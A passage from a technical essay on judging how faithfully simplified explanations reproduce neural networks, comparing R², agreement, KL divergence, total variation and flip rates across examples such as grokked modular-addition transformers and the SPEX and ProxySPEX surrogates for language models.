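The same problem arises in distillation, where a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the example of three models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second therefore looks like a better copy of the third, even though all three were trained independently. As a control, they suggest training another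 student in the same way from a different teacher. If it agrees with the original teacher as often as the original student does, the original student's agreement with its teacher comes from both being accurate.

The *error consistency* score includes a similar correction. It compares how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong with the rate expected if their errors were independent. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that a difference in accuracy limits how high the score can be. If both classifiers have an accuracy of 50%, the score can range from −1 to 1.

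Measuring agreement only requires comparing two lists of predicted classes. Stanton and colleagues did this on MNIST with a teacher trained on 200 images, which reached about 85% accuracy. A student with the same architecture and enough examples to imitate agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. Two models with 85% accuracy could agree on as few as 70%, so this student had also copied the teacher's mistakes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed far below 99%. With few examples to imitate, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so some of their decisions must have differed.

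### Adding numbers with five frequencies

An approximation can also outperform the network it is meant to explain. The best-known case is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 112 and returns 113 logits, one for each value of $a+b$ modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. It memorised the training pairs quickly but began to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

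The natural basis here consists of sine and cosine waves in $a$ and $b$, and their products. If all pairs are equally likely, these functions are uncorrelated, so after rescaling they form an orthonormal basis in the sense used throughout. Nanda and colleagues found that the logits are concentrated on five frequencies and are close to

$$\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\Big),\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\},$$

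where $c$ is the candidate answer. At the correct answer every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but with a tiny margin. For $k=14$, the cosine is 0.998 for an answer that is off by 8. For $k=35$ the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two waves nearly cancels it.

With fitted weights $\alpha_k$, this sum explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues also measured the test loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct answer. Replacing the original logits with the five-term sum reduced the loss from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$, about one fifth of its original value.

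Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies directly from the network's logits. Keeping only 40 of the 12,769 Fourier components, eight for each key frequency, reduced the loss by 70%, to $7.24\times10^{-8}$. Four more networks trained from other random starts had three or four key frequencies each, and the same restriction to key frequencies reduced their losses by 70% to 74%. Removing the key frequencies from these four networks while keeping everything else raised the losses to between 6.5 and 11, above the $\ln 113\approx4.7$ expected from random guessing.

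These results don't include a per-input agreement rate, but we can infer it from the loss. If a model gives the wrong answer for a pair, the correct answer has a probability of at most one half, so that pair has a loss of at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The test set contains about 8,940 pairs, so a single error would raise the average loss to at least $7.8\times10^{-5}$, more than 300 times the loss of the original network. The network and the five-term formula must therefore both be right on every test pair, which means they always agree there, even though the formula drops 5% of the variance.

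### How a truncation can do better than the network

The loss compares each model with the correct sums, not with the other model, so a truncation scores better if the terms it drops were hurting the network's performance. These terms need not be systematically wrong to do so. Take two fair $\pm1$ inputs and suppose the correct label is $x_1$. Let the network's logit difference be

$$f=2x_1+x_2 .$$

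The truncation $2x_1$ has an R² of 80%. On half of the inputs $x_2$ agrees with $x_1$, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. On the other half it gives 0.73. The truncation gives 0.88 every time. The average losses are

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{-3})+\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{-1})\approx0.181\quad\text{and}\quad\ln(1+e^{-2})\approx0.127 .$$

The truncation has a 30% lower loss than the network and makes the same decisions, but its probabilities differ from the network's on every input. The loss is a convex function of the logit difference, so the extra term raises the loss more on inputs where it reduces the margin than it lowers the loss on the others.

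The same effect is large enough to account for the modular-addition result. When a network gives the correct answer a probability close to 1, its loss is roughly $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the gap between the correct logit and the largest incorrect one. A loss of $4.7\times10^{-8}$ corresponds to a gap of about 17. Random Gaussian variation in the gap with standard deviation $s$ multiplies the average loss by $e^{s^2/2}$, so $s\approx1.8$ is enough to raise it fivefold. Reducing the loss by the same factor raises the probability of the correct answer only from 0.99999976 to 0.99999995.

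According to Nanda and colleagues, the extra components are mostly remnants of memorised training data. They identify a final "cleanup" phase of training, in which weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removes these remnants. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) similarly concludes that, in two-layer networks, weight decay prunes frequencies the solution does not use.

Before cleanup is complete, the key frequencies and the whole network also make different decisions. Nanda and colleagues found that during training the key frequencies alone gave higher accuracy than the whole network. The two must then disagree on at least as large a share of inputs as the gap in accuracy, because of the upper limit on agreement. The same happens in the two-input example if $f$ is changed to $x_1+1.5x_2$. The network's answer then depends only on $x_2$ and is right half the time,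 while the single term $x_1$ is always right and so disagrees with the network on half of the inputs. The cleaner formula is a poor predictor of the half-trained network's answers.

### What happened in similar networks

How well a few frequencies approximate a network can depend on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that removing the non-key frequencies has a negligible effect on the loss for modular addition but makes it significantly worse for modular subtraction. The number of frequencies a network uses also depends on its architecture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that networks with one hidden layer and no attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for sums modulo 113, whereas one-layer transformers used far fewer.

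Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59 and found that they computed the sum differently. One had ordinary attention, and its logits followed the cosine formula above, which they call the "clock". The other had fixed, uniform attention. For each frequency, its logits followed a "pizza" formula,

$$|\cos u|\,\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{59}(a+b-c)\Big),\qquad u=\frac{\pi k}{59}(a-b).$$

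Here $u$ is half the angle between $a$ and $b$ when the numbers are placed around a circle. When $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other, $|\cos u|$ is close to zero, so all the logits are close to zero and so is the margin.

Removing frequencies reveals this difference. Zhong and colleagues reduced each network's input representation to three circles, which roughly means three frequencies. The clock network still answered every pair correctly, while the pizza network answered 91.4% correctly. If the pizza network was originally right on every pair, the reduction changed 8.6% of its answers. (A footnote gives 99.7% for the network's three main circles, so the result seems to depend on which circles are kept.) With only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors occurred at particular values of $a-b$.

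R² is a weak test of which formula a network follows. If a network followed the pizza formula exactly at one frequency, the best multiple of the clock formula would still explain $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the variance in its logits. After isolating one circle, Zhong and colleagues measured an R² of about 75% for the clock formula and 99% for the pizza formula.

In a complete network, the formula for the main mechanism can explain less variance than the formula for a different one. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers with fixed attention, which mainly use the pizza mechanism. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits of their main model, while the pizza formula explained only 86%. They traced this to small secondary frequencies. Each hidden neuron responds mostly to one frequency, which for most neurons accounts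 for over 96% of the variance in their input. Most neurons also respond weakly to twice that frequency, which adds a term proportional to $-\cos 2u$ to the factor $|\cos u|$.

Such a term can matter far more than its variance suggests. The integrals that Yip and colleagues derive imply that a secondary wave with 3% of the variance in a neuron's input adds a term about 0.4 times as large as the main one.

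| Half-angle $u$ between the inputs | Main term $\lvert\cos u\rvert$ | Secondary term $-0.4\cos 2u$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The sum varies much less than the main term, which is why the clock formula fits the complete network so well. A secondary term of this size raises the formula's R² from 81% to 99%. At 90°, where the main term vanishes, the secondary term provides the entire margin for that frequency. An explanation that kept only each neuron's main frequency would retain nearly all the variance in the neurons' inputs but lose this correction where it matters most. Other key frequencies could still give the right answer on those pairs, and Yip and colleagues don't report how many decisions would change.

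In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a fitted formula is right on every test pair but the network is not. They trained networks with two hidden layers to add modulo 31 and kept 40% of the pairs, about 384, for testing. In a modified version, they rescaled the training signals so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received a signal of the same size. They then fitted a trigonometric function to the logits of a standard network and of a modified one, and both functions classified every test pair correctly. The standard networks had an average accuracy of 99.8%, and the modified networks 97.6%. A modified network with average accuracy would therefore disagree with its fitted formula on about nine test pairs, the ones it gets wrong.

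## Sparse Fourier explanations of language models

Researchers could run the modular addition network on every possible input, but a language model has far too many possible prompts for that. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) and its successor, *ProxySPEX* (Butler and colleagues), therefore explain one prompt at a time. They hide parts of the prompt, record how the output changes, and look for a small set of parities that accounts for the changes.

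The parts can be words, sentences or patches of an image. A mask replaces some of them with a placeholder token and leaves the others visible, so a prompt with $n$ parts has $2^n$ masks. The value function reduces the model's output under each mask to a single number. For film reviews, Kang and colleagues use the logit of the "positive" class. For questions with a written answer, they use the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the answer it wrote for the full prompt. If visible parts are coded as $+1$ and hidden parts as $-1$, the value function has an ordinary parity expansion.

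Terms with two or more words can capture effects that single-word terms miss. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. SPEX finds a term for the pair, which makes sense because either word alone would make the sentence negative.

### Finding large coefficients with an error-correcting code

A review of 300 words has about $2\times10^{90}$ coefficients. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that each large one involves only a few words.

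A four-word input illustrates its method. We query only the four masks in which words 1 and 3 are both visible or both hidden, and likewise words 2 and 4. On these masks $x_3=x_1$ and $x_4=x_2$, so the parities $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_4$, $x_2x_3$ and $x_3x_4$ are identical, and we can learn only the sum of their coefficients from the four outputs. If one of these coefficients is 2 and the others are zero, the sum is 2, but we don't yet know which parity has the nonzero coefficient. To find out, we query the same four masks with the state of word 1 reversed. If the sum changes to $-2$, the parity contains word 1. If reversing word 2 instead leaves the sum at 2, the parity does not contain word 2. Testing words 3 and 4 in the same way identifies the parity, for example as $x_1x_4$.

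SPEX reverses many words at once, in patterns taken from a BCH code, which is an error-correcting code. Each pattern yields one sign, and a standard decoder works out the set of words from the signs. With the settings Kang and colleagues chose, 45 patterns are enough for a 300-word review, whereas reversing one word at a time would take 300 extra batches. The basic decoder is certain to succeed if the number of words in the set plus the number of misread signs is at most five. Signs can be misread because many small coefficients contribute to the same sum.

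SPEX ties the words together in three random ways, with 256 masks each. It subtracts every coefficient it finds from the sums that include it, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, and then decodes again. A 300-word review needs 46 batches of masks for each way of tying the words, including the batch with no reversal, for a total of $3\times256\times46=35{,}328$ model calls. The number of calls grows slowly with length, to 43,008 for 1,000 words.

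### Reading coefficients from boosted trees

ProxySPEX draws its masks independently, with each part of the input visible half the time, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the recorded outputs. These are small decision trees added one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. Each tree has an exact parity expansion, which can be computed from the leaves upwards. At a split on $x_i$, the visible and hidden branches each have a coefficient for every parity. Half the sum of these two coefficients is the coefficient of the same parity in the combined tree, and half their difference is the coefficient of that parity multiplied by $x_i$.

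For example, let a tree return 1 when "never" is hidden. When "never" is visible, it returns 3 if "fails" is visible too and $-3$ if not. The visible branch is $3x_2$ and the hidden branch is the constant 1, so the tree equals

$$0.5-0.5\,x_1+1.5\,x_2+1.5\,x_1x_2 .$$

ProxySPEX adds up the expansions of all the trees and keeps the largest coefficients. A final regression then refits their values to the model's outputs if this improves the cross-validation score.

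The example has a term for the pair and a term for each of its words. Butler and colleagues found the same pattern in language and image models. They ran SPEX on 20 reviews and 20 image captions until its R² exceeded 0.9, then ranked the coefficients it found. Removing one part from a large coefficient's set gave another large coefficient more than 80% of the time on average. This measurement covers only the coefficients that SPEX can recover, which may not include all the important ones. The trees performed poorly on simulated functions made of ten random five-part parities with no smaller terms. Neither method is suited to finding an isolated parity of 100 inputs, like the one that accounted for half of the total influence in the earlier example.

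On the reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched the R² of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls, but it ran only about three times as fast on reviews and five times as fast on captions. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, or about 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word input.

They also found that about 200 coefficients gave practically the same R² as a much larger set on these two tasks. For comparison, a 300-word input has 44,850 pairwise coefficients alone. The rest of the recovered coefficients therefore added little, but the 200 can still leave much of the model's variance unexplained. The caption task also used CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match and is not a language model.

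Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, object that coefficients read from the trees describe the trees and not the model. The optional regression corrects the sizes of the kept terms, but it cannot restore a term the trees missed. Their method, ProxySHAP, adds an estimate of the interactions in the residual. This correction works well for prompts with fewer than about 30 parts. For longer prompts it is often too noisy, especially for groups of three or more parts, and they recommend omitting it unless the number of masks is very large. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP estimated interaction scores more accurately than ProxySPEX, often by a wide margin.

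### R² over random masks

Kang and colleagues call R² "faithfulness". They define it over all $2^n$ masks of a prompt, estimate it on 10,000 random test masks, and average over prompts. Butler and colleagues use 1,000 test masks. The table compares SPEX with three methods that give each part of the prompt a single score. LIME and Banzhaf fit a linear function to the outputs for masked prompts. SHAP takes the difference between the outputs for the full and empty prompts and divides it among the parts. DROP and HotpotQA are sets of questions about longer texts.

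| Task | Length | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX beats the best single-score method by 0.04 to 0.16 in these rows. The gap is larger on short HotpotQA prompts, where SPEX scores 0.87 and the best single-score method scores 0.38. ProxySPEX improves on the LASSO, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, by about 15% to 25% on average.

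Except on short reviews, these values are far below the 95% and 99% of the earlier examples. If the outputs were jointly Gaussian and the decision threshold were at their mean, an R² of 0.76 would give a flip rate of 16%, and an R² of 0.62 would give 21%. So even a clear gain in R² might prevent a changed decision on only about one input in twenty.

The negative values for SHAP partly reflect the choice of masks. Suppose a prompt has five words, and the output is 1 when all five are visible and 0 otherwise. SHAP gives each word a score of 1/5. The sum of the visible words' scores matches the output for the full prompt and for the empty one. On a typical mask, however, the sum is about 0.5 when the output is 0, and over all 32 masks its R² is $-7.9$. Kang and colleagues note that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the unmasked prompt, and that predicting the outputs for other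 masks is a different task.

### Removing words, matching annotations and pruning heads

Kang and colleagues also test whether a surrogate can identify the parts that matter most. For a given $r$, they use the surrogate to predict which $r$ parts would change the output most if removed. They then remove those parts from the full prompt and measure the actual change in the model's output, divided by the size of the original output.

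The results mostly agree with R². On prompts too long for other interaction methods, SPEX found more influential parts than the single-score methods did. With $8n\log_2 n$ masks, ProxySPEX beat the LASSO on all four of its datasets. SPEX beat the LASSO only on reviews, which Butler and colleagues attribute to too few masks, a shortage that also lowered SPEX's R². In a similar test on CLIP, Thies and colleagues added and removed parts in order of importance, and the methods compared much as they did on R².

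On HotpotQA prompts of 32 to 63 sentences, SPEX had an R² of 0.57, and the second-order Faith-Banzhaf index, which Kang and colleagues show is the degree-2 truncation written in another basis, had 0.59. SPEX still did better on the removal test, so a difference of 0.02 in R² is evidently not enough to determine which surrogate is more useful for finding influential sentences.

A large removal score does not imply a changed decision, since a logit difference can fall from 4 to 1 without changing sign.

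HotpotQA also comes with human annotations of the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and averaged the share of sentences in them that annotators had marked. SPEX scored higher than two third-order indices at every number of masks they tried. In one prompt of 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. The R² ranking was different on prompts of 16 to 31 sentences, where the third-order Faith-Banzhaf index reached 0.72 and SPEX 0.67.

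The annotation test compares the explanation with people's judgement, so an accurate explanation would score badly if the model reached its answer from sentences the annotators didn't mark. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) object that the annotators only listed the relevant text and didn't show how the pieces combine, which is what SPEX is meant to find. Yu also co-authored both SPEX papers. Sanchez and Yu grade SPEX on five tiers of evidence, rating it "partial" on three and "unaddressed" on the other two, which concern whether different users would understand its results in the same way and whether anyone has confirmed them by a new intervention.

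A small intervention of this sort exists. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, and the model chose the wrong answer 92% of the time. SPEX detected a strong negative interaction among four words: the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" alone with a synonym had little effect, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This experiment measured the model's actual answers to readable text without placeholders. However, it covered only one prompt, and the paper does not report replacing four other words for comparison.

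Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a transformer. Each mask switches off some heads of Llama 3.1 8B, and the value is the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice history questions. They worked on 96 heads in three neighbouring layers at a time, tried 5,000 random subsets, and used each surrogate, ProxySPEX and the LASSO, to choose which heads to keep. On 111 other questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with the LASSO or with the best random subset.

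The later article by Butler and colleagues reports that pruning can even make the model more accurate. A more accurate pruned model must answer some questions differently from the original, so this test measures how well a method finds useful heads, not how faithfully the surrogate copies the model. Interactions may also matter less for some pruning tasks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a method with one score per head found the heads needed for mathematics about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500. But ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original evaluation budget and searched 96 heads, while the simpler method searched 1,024.

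Neither the SPEX paper nor the ProxySPEX paper reports how often the surrogate and the model would make the same decision. This would have been easy to measure for reviews, because the model had already processed every test mask, but the value function would have to be the difference between the two logits instead of one of them. For written answers, the log-probability of the original answer does not show whether the model would still give it, so one would need to generate a new answer for each mask or compare the original with a specific alternative.

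### How far the full prompt is from the test masks

A random mask hides about half of the prompt. For a 300-word prompt, the number of visible words has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{300}/2\approx8.7$. The full prompt, which the user wants explained, is therefore about 17 standard deviations from the mean. Prompts with only a few words missing are nearly as far away. The probability that a mask leaves 200 or more words visible is about four in a billion. In a test set of 10,000 masks, the chance that even one leaves 190 or more visible is less than 3%.

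R² over these masks is thus almost unaffected by errors near the full prompt. Suppose a surrogate is perfect when fewer than 200 words are visible and wrong by 10 logits otherwise. Its mean squared error is about $4\times10^{-7}$. If the model's output has a variance of 1, R² is 99.99996%, even though the surrogate is wrong by 10 logits on the full prompt, which it is meant to explain.

There is a general bound on how much an error can grow under new inputs. Let $P$ be the distribution used for testing, $Q$ the distribution of the new inputs, and $r$ the residual. Then

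$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r^2]=\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,r(x)^2\ \le\ \max_x\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_P[r^2].$$

The mean squared error on the new masks is at most the error on the old masks multiplied by the largest density ratio. For 300 words and uniform test masks, this ratio is enormous unless the new masks are distributed almost the same way as the old ones.

| New inputs | Largest density ratio |
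|---|---|
| Each word visible with probability 51% | 380 |
| Each word visible with probability 60% | $6\times10^{23}$ |
| Each word visible with probability 90% | $4\times10^{76}$ |
| Full prompt only | $2\times10^{90}$ |

The mean squared error on random masks would have to be below $5\times10^{-93}$ to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on the full prompt. Without further assumptions, no better bound is possible, because a residual that is zero on every mask except the full prompt reaches it.

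Assuming a low degree limits the error at any single mask, but the limit is too loose to be useful. If the model and the surrogate both had degree at most 2, the residual would have at most 45,151 terms. Every parity is $+1$ or $-1$, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the squared residual at any mask would be at most 45,151 times its average over all masks. At an R² of 0.75, the root mean square error is half a standard deviation of the output, so the error on the full prompt could still be as large as 106 standard deviations.

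Real residuals are probably much less extreme. The removal tests start from the full prompt, and surrogates fitted to half-hidden text still identified influential words in these tests. This is better evidence about the full prompt than R² is, but it shows only that the surrogate can rank words, not that it predicts the output correctly. Testing its predictions against the model's output on the full prompt, and on versions with a few words hidden, would take only a handful of extra model calls.

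### Reasons for uniform masks, and an alternative

Kang and colleagues have good mathematical reasons for using the parity basis. The parities are orthonormal under uniform masks, so small random variations in the outputs cause only small errors in the coefficients. Other bases can amplify this noise. For example, the value function can be expanded in AND terms, which equal 1 when every word in a group is visible and 0 otherwise. The coefficient for a group of five words is a sum of 32 outputs with alternating signs. If each output has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the coefficient has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$. Kang and colleagues say that an earlier algorithm based on AND terms fails in practice for this reason. The decoding step in SPEX also depends on the algebra of parities.

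Another stated advantage is that exact formulas convert the parity coefficients into other scores, including Shapley values. The conversion is exact for the surrogate, but the problem of distance returns because Shapley values depend directly on the outputs for the full and empty prompts, which uniform masks almost never produce.

LIME gives more weight to masks that hide few words, and SHAP to masks that hide very few or nearly all of them. Testing every method on masks sampled uniformly at random therefore favours methods fitted to that distribution, such as Banzhaf, although LIME did about as well as Banzhaf in most of Kang and colleagues' comparisons.

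Thies and colleagues usually choose the number of visible parts first, with every number from 0 to $n$ equally likely, and then choose a random set of that size. For 300 words, each independent draw has a 1 in 301 chance of giving the full prompt. If one also measured the error on masks drawn this way, the largest density ratio would be at most 301 for any new distribution that gives masks of the same size equal probability. The root mean square error could then grow by a factor of at most 17.3, even on the full prompt. However, the parities are no longer orthonormal under this sampling, because the visibility of any two words has a correlation of 1/3.

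## Comparing outputs by KL divergence and by flip rate

For film reviews, Kang and colleagues expanded the logit of a single class, but only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A truncated expansion can therefore have a high R² on each logit and still fail to reproduce the probabilities or the decisions.

### A shared offset with 99% of the variance

Take two fair $\pm1$ inputs and a network with the logits

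$$z_1=10x_1+x_2,\qquad z_2=10x_1-x_2 .$$

The term $10x_1$ is an offset shared by both logits. Its variance is 100 and the other term's is 1, so a truncation that keeps only the offset has an R² of $100/101$, or 99%, on each logit. But the network's logit difference is $2x_2$, while the truncation's is always zero. The network therefore gives the first class a probability of 0.88 or 0.12, and the truncation always gives it 0.5. Any fixed rule for breaking the truncation's ties matches the network on half of the inputs, which is chance. R² excludes the constant term, and so ignores an offset that is the same for every input, but it still counts this one because it varies with $x_1$.

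Language models have offsets of this kind. They compute each token's logit as the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's output vector. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) points out that the average logit is therefore the dot product of the hidden state and the average output vector. Training tends to shift all the output vectors in a common direction, so the average logit can be far from zero, and it changes with the prompt. Subtracting the average vector from every token's vector makes the average logit zero and leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged.

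One can do the same before measuring R² by subtracting the mean logit for each input from every logit on that input. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) centres logits this way so that a change common to all tokens does not count as an effect. In the example, the centred logits are $x_2$ and $-x_2$, and the offset-only truncation has an R² of zero. Centring is easy to combine with an orthonormal expansion, since each centred coefficient is the original coefficient minus its average over the classes.

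*Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) notes the same freedom in distillation: a student can minimise the KL divergence from its teacher while its logits differ from the teacher's by a constant shift. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, nevertheless got better students by training on squared logit error than on KL divergence. Their result is about training, where a target can help even if part of it has no effect on the predictions.

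### KL divergence for small errors

Centring removes the offset but still gives every class the same weight, including classes that the network considers almost impossible. KL divergence weights them by probability. Let $p_c$ be the network's probability for class $c$, let $q_c$ be the approximation's, and let $e_c$ be the approximation's logit minus the network's. By definition,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

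Writing both sets of probabilities in terms of logits gives $\ln(p_c/q_c)=-e_c+\ln\sum_k p_k e^{e_k}$. Averaging over the classes with weights $p_c$, and writing $\bar e=\sum_c p_c e_c$ for the weighted average error, we get

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln\sum_c p_c\,e^{\,e_c-\bar e}.$$

A shared offset adds the same number to every $e_c$ and to $\bar e$, so it cancels exactly, however large it is. If the remaining errors are small, we can expand the exponential to second order. The first-order term averages to zero, which leaves

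$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac12\sum_c p_c\,(e_c-\bar e)^2 .$$

The KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit error across classes, with each class weighted by the network's probability for it. An error that shifts all logits equally does not contribute. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) derives this from the second derivatives of the loss, which are zero in that direction.

With two classes, an error of $\delta$ in the logit difference produces a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12p(1-p)\delta^2$, where $p$ is the probability of either class. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the two classes are equally likely and shrinks as the network becomes more confident. An error of 0.5 towards the threshold gives a divergence of 0.031 nats when the network's probability is 50%, 0.0015 nats at 99%, and 0.00015 nats at 99.9%, while the squared logit error is the same in all three cases. The smaller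 divergence at high confidence is reasonable, because in the last case the probability only falls from 99.9% to 99.8%.

This reduction does not apply to large errors. If the network's logit difference is 5 and the approximation's is $-5$, the formula gives 0.33 nats, but the exact KL divergence is 4.9 nats.

In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which logit error and KL divergence moved in opposite directions. They rounded the last layer of Phi-4-mini, a small language model, to 4 bits per weight. Before rounding, they subtracted a multiple of the average token vector from every token's vector, which changes the rounding errors but not the unrounded model's probabilities. When they subtracted four times the average, the KL divergence from the original model fell from 1.23 to 0.35 nats, although the total logit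 error rose. The errors had shrunk on likely tokens, which KL divergence weights most.

### The earlier examples on four measures

A further measure, total variation, compares the probabilities directly:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_c|p_c-q_c| .$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other. With two classes, it is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of the first class.

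The table gives all the measures for four truncations. Each function is treated as a logit difference, except in the offset example, where R² is for the separate logits. The third row is the counterexample $10.1+10x_1+0.5\chi$ from the section on decisions, truncated to $10.1+10x_1$.

| Truncation | R² | Flip rate | Mean KL (nats) | Mean TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared offset only | 99.0% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
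| Degree-1 part of three-bit majority | 75% | 0% | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Counterexample | 99.75% | 25% | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| Counterexample with all coefficients multiplied by ten | 99.75% | 25% | 0.38 | 0.24 |

In the counterexample, half of the inputs have outputs near 20 and add almost nothing to the KL divergence. The other half have an error of 0.5 near the threshold, which adds about 0.030 nats per input, so the mean over all inputs is 0.015 nats. All the flips are near-ties, with first-class probabilities of 0.40 and 0.52.

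Multiplying every coefficient by ten changes neither R² nor the flip rate, but it raises the mean KL divergence 25-fold. On the flipped inputs, the network now gives the first class a probability of 0.018, while the truncation gives it 0.73, so the KL divergence on each is 1.2 nats. A flip rate of 25% can therefore mean that the truncation picks a different class where the network gives the two classes similar probabilities, or where it gives one class a probability near 1.

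In the majority example, truncation never changes a decision, yet it scores worse on both KL divergence and total variation than the counterexample, where truncation changes a quarter of decisions. This is because both measures include errors in confidence, and the majority truncation has the wrong confidence on every input.

A small KL divergence does limit the number of confident reversals. To reverse a decision in which the network gives one class at least 90%, the approximation must give that class at most 50%, which costs at least

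$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.37\text{ nats}.$$

A mean KL divergence of 0.015 therefore allows such reversals on at most about 4% of inputs, whatever the number of classes. When the network's probability is 60%, a reversal can occur with a divergence of only 0.02 nats, so the limit is nearly useless for close decisions.

### Faults of each measure

Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (*Accuracy is Not Enough*, 2026) prefer total variation to KL divergence because KL divergence has no upper limit and a few unlikely outputs can dominate it. Suppose the network gives two classes probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the approximation's logit for the unlikely class is too low by 50. The approximation's probabilities are then practically 100% and 0%. The total variation is only 0.01, but the KL divergence is 0.49 nats, more than in the tenfold counterexample. Polynomial truncations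 are prone to such large logit errors because their values can become very large at unusual inputs.

KL divergence also depends on which distribution supplies the weights. The reversal above gives a divergence of 1.2 nats, but it would give 2.4 if we weighted the classes by the truncation's probabilities instead of the network's. All the figures here use the network's probabilities, which are the natural choice because the network is the function to be explained.

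Total variation is bounded and symmetric, and it has a direct meaning if a model samples its outputs. It is the smallest probability with which two samples, one from each distribution, can differ. It also limits flips. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that the top class can change only if the total variation is at least half the gap between the network's two highest probabilities. For the new class to overtake the old one, the old class's loss and the new class's gain must together cover the gap, and neither can exceed the total variation. For any $h>0$ it follows that

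$$\text{flip rate}\le\Pr(\text{gap}<h)+\frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}}{h},$$

where TV is the mean over inputs. This is the earlier flip-rate bound with probabilities in place of logits, and it is similarly loose.

The flip rate is the easiest of these measures to interpret, but it can miss large changes. Qamar and colleagues found that two small language models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, answered "True" to every question in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and kept doing so as their weights were compressed to about 2 bits each. The flip rate was zero throughout, and the accuracy stayed at 62.2%, the share of questions whose answer is "True". Always answering "True" would give the same results, so a flip rate of zero on such data doesn't show that an explanation has captured the model.

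### Changed answers in compressed language models

Most measurements that compare KL divergence and flip rate come from compressed language models, and compression differs from truncation. A compressed model keeps nearly the whole network but rounds weights, sets some to zero or drops a few layers, and the resulting errors often resemble random noise. The residual from truncation is a specific function of the inputs and can be largest where the decision is close.

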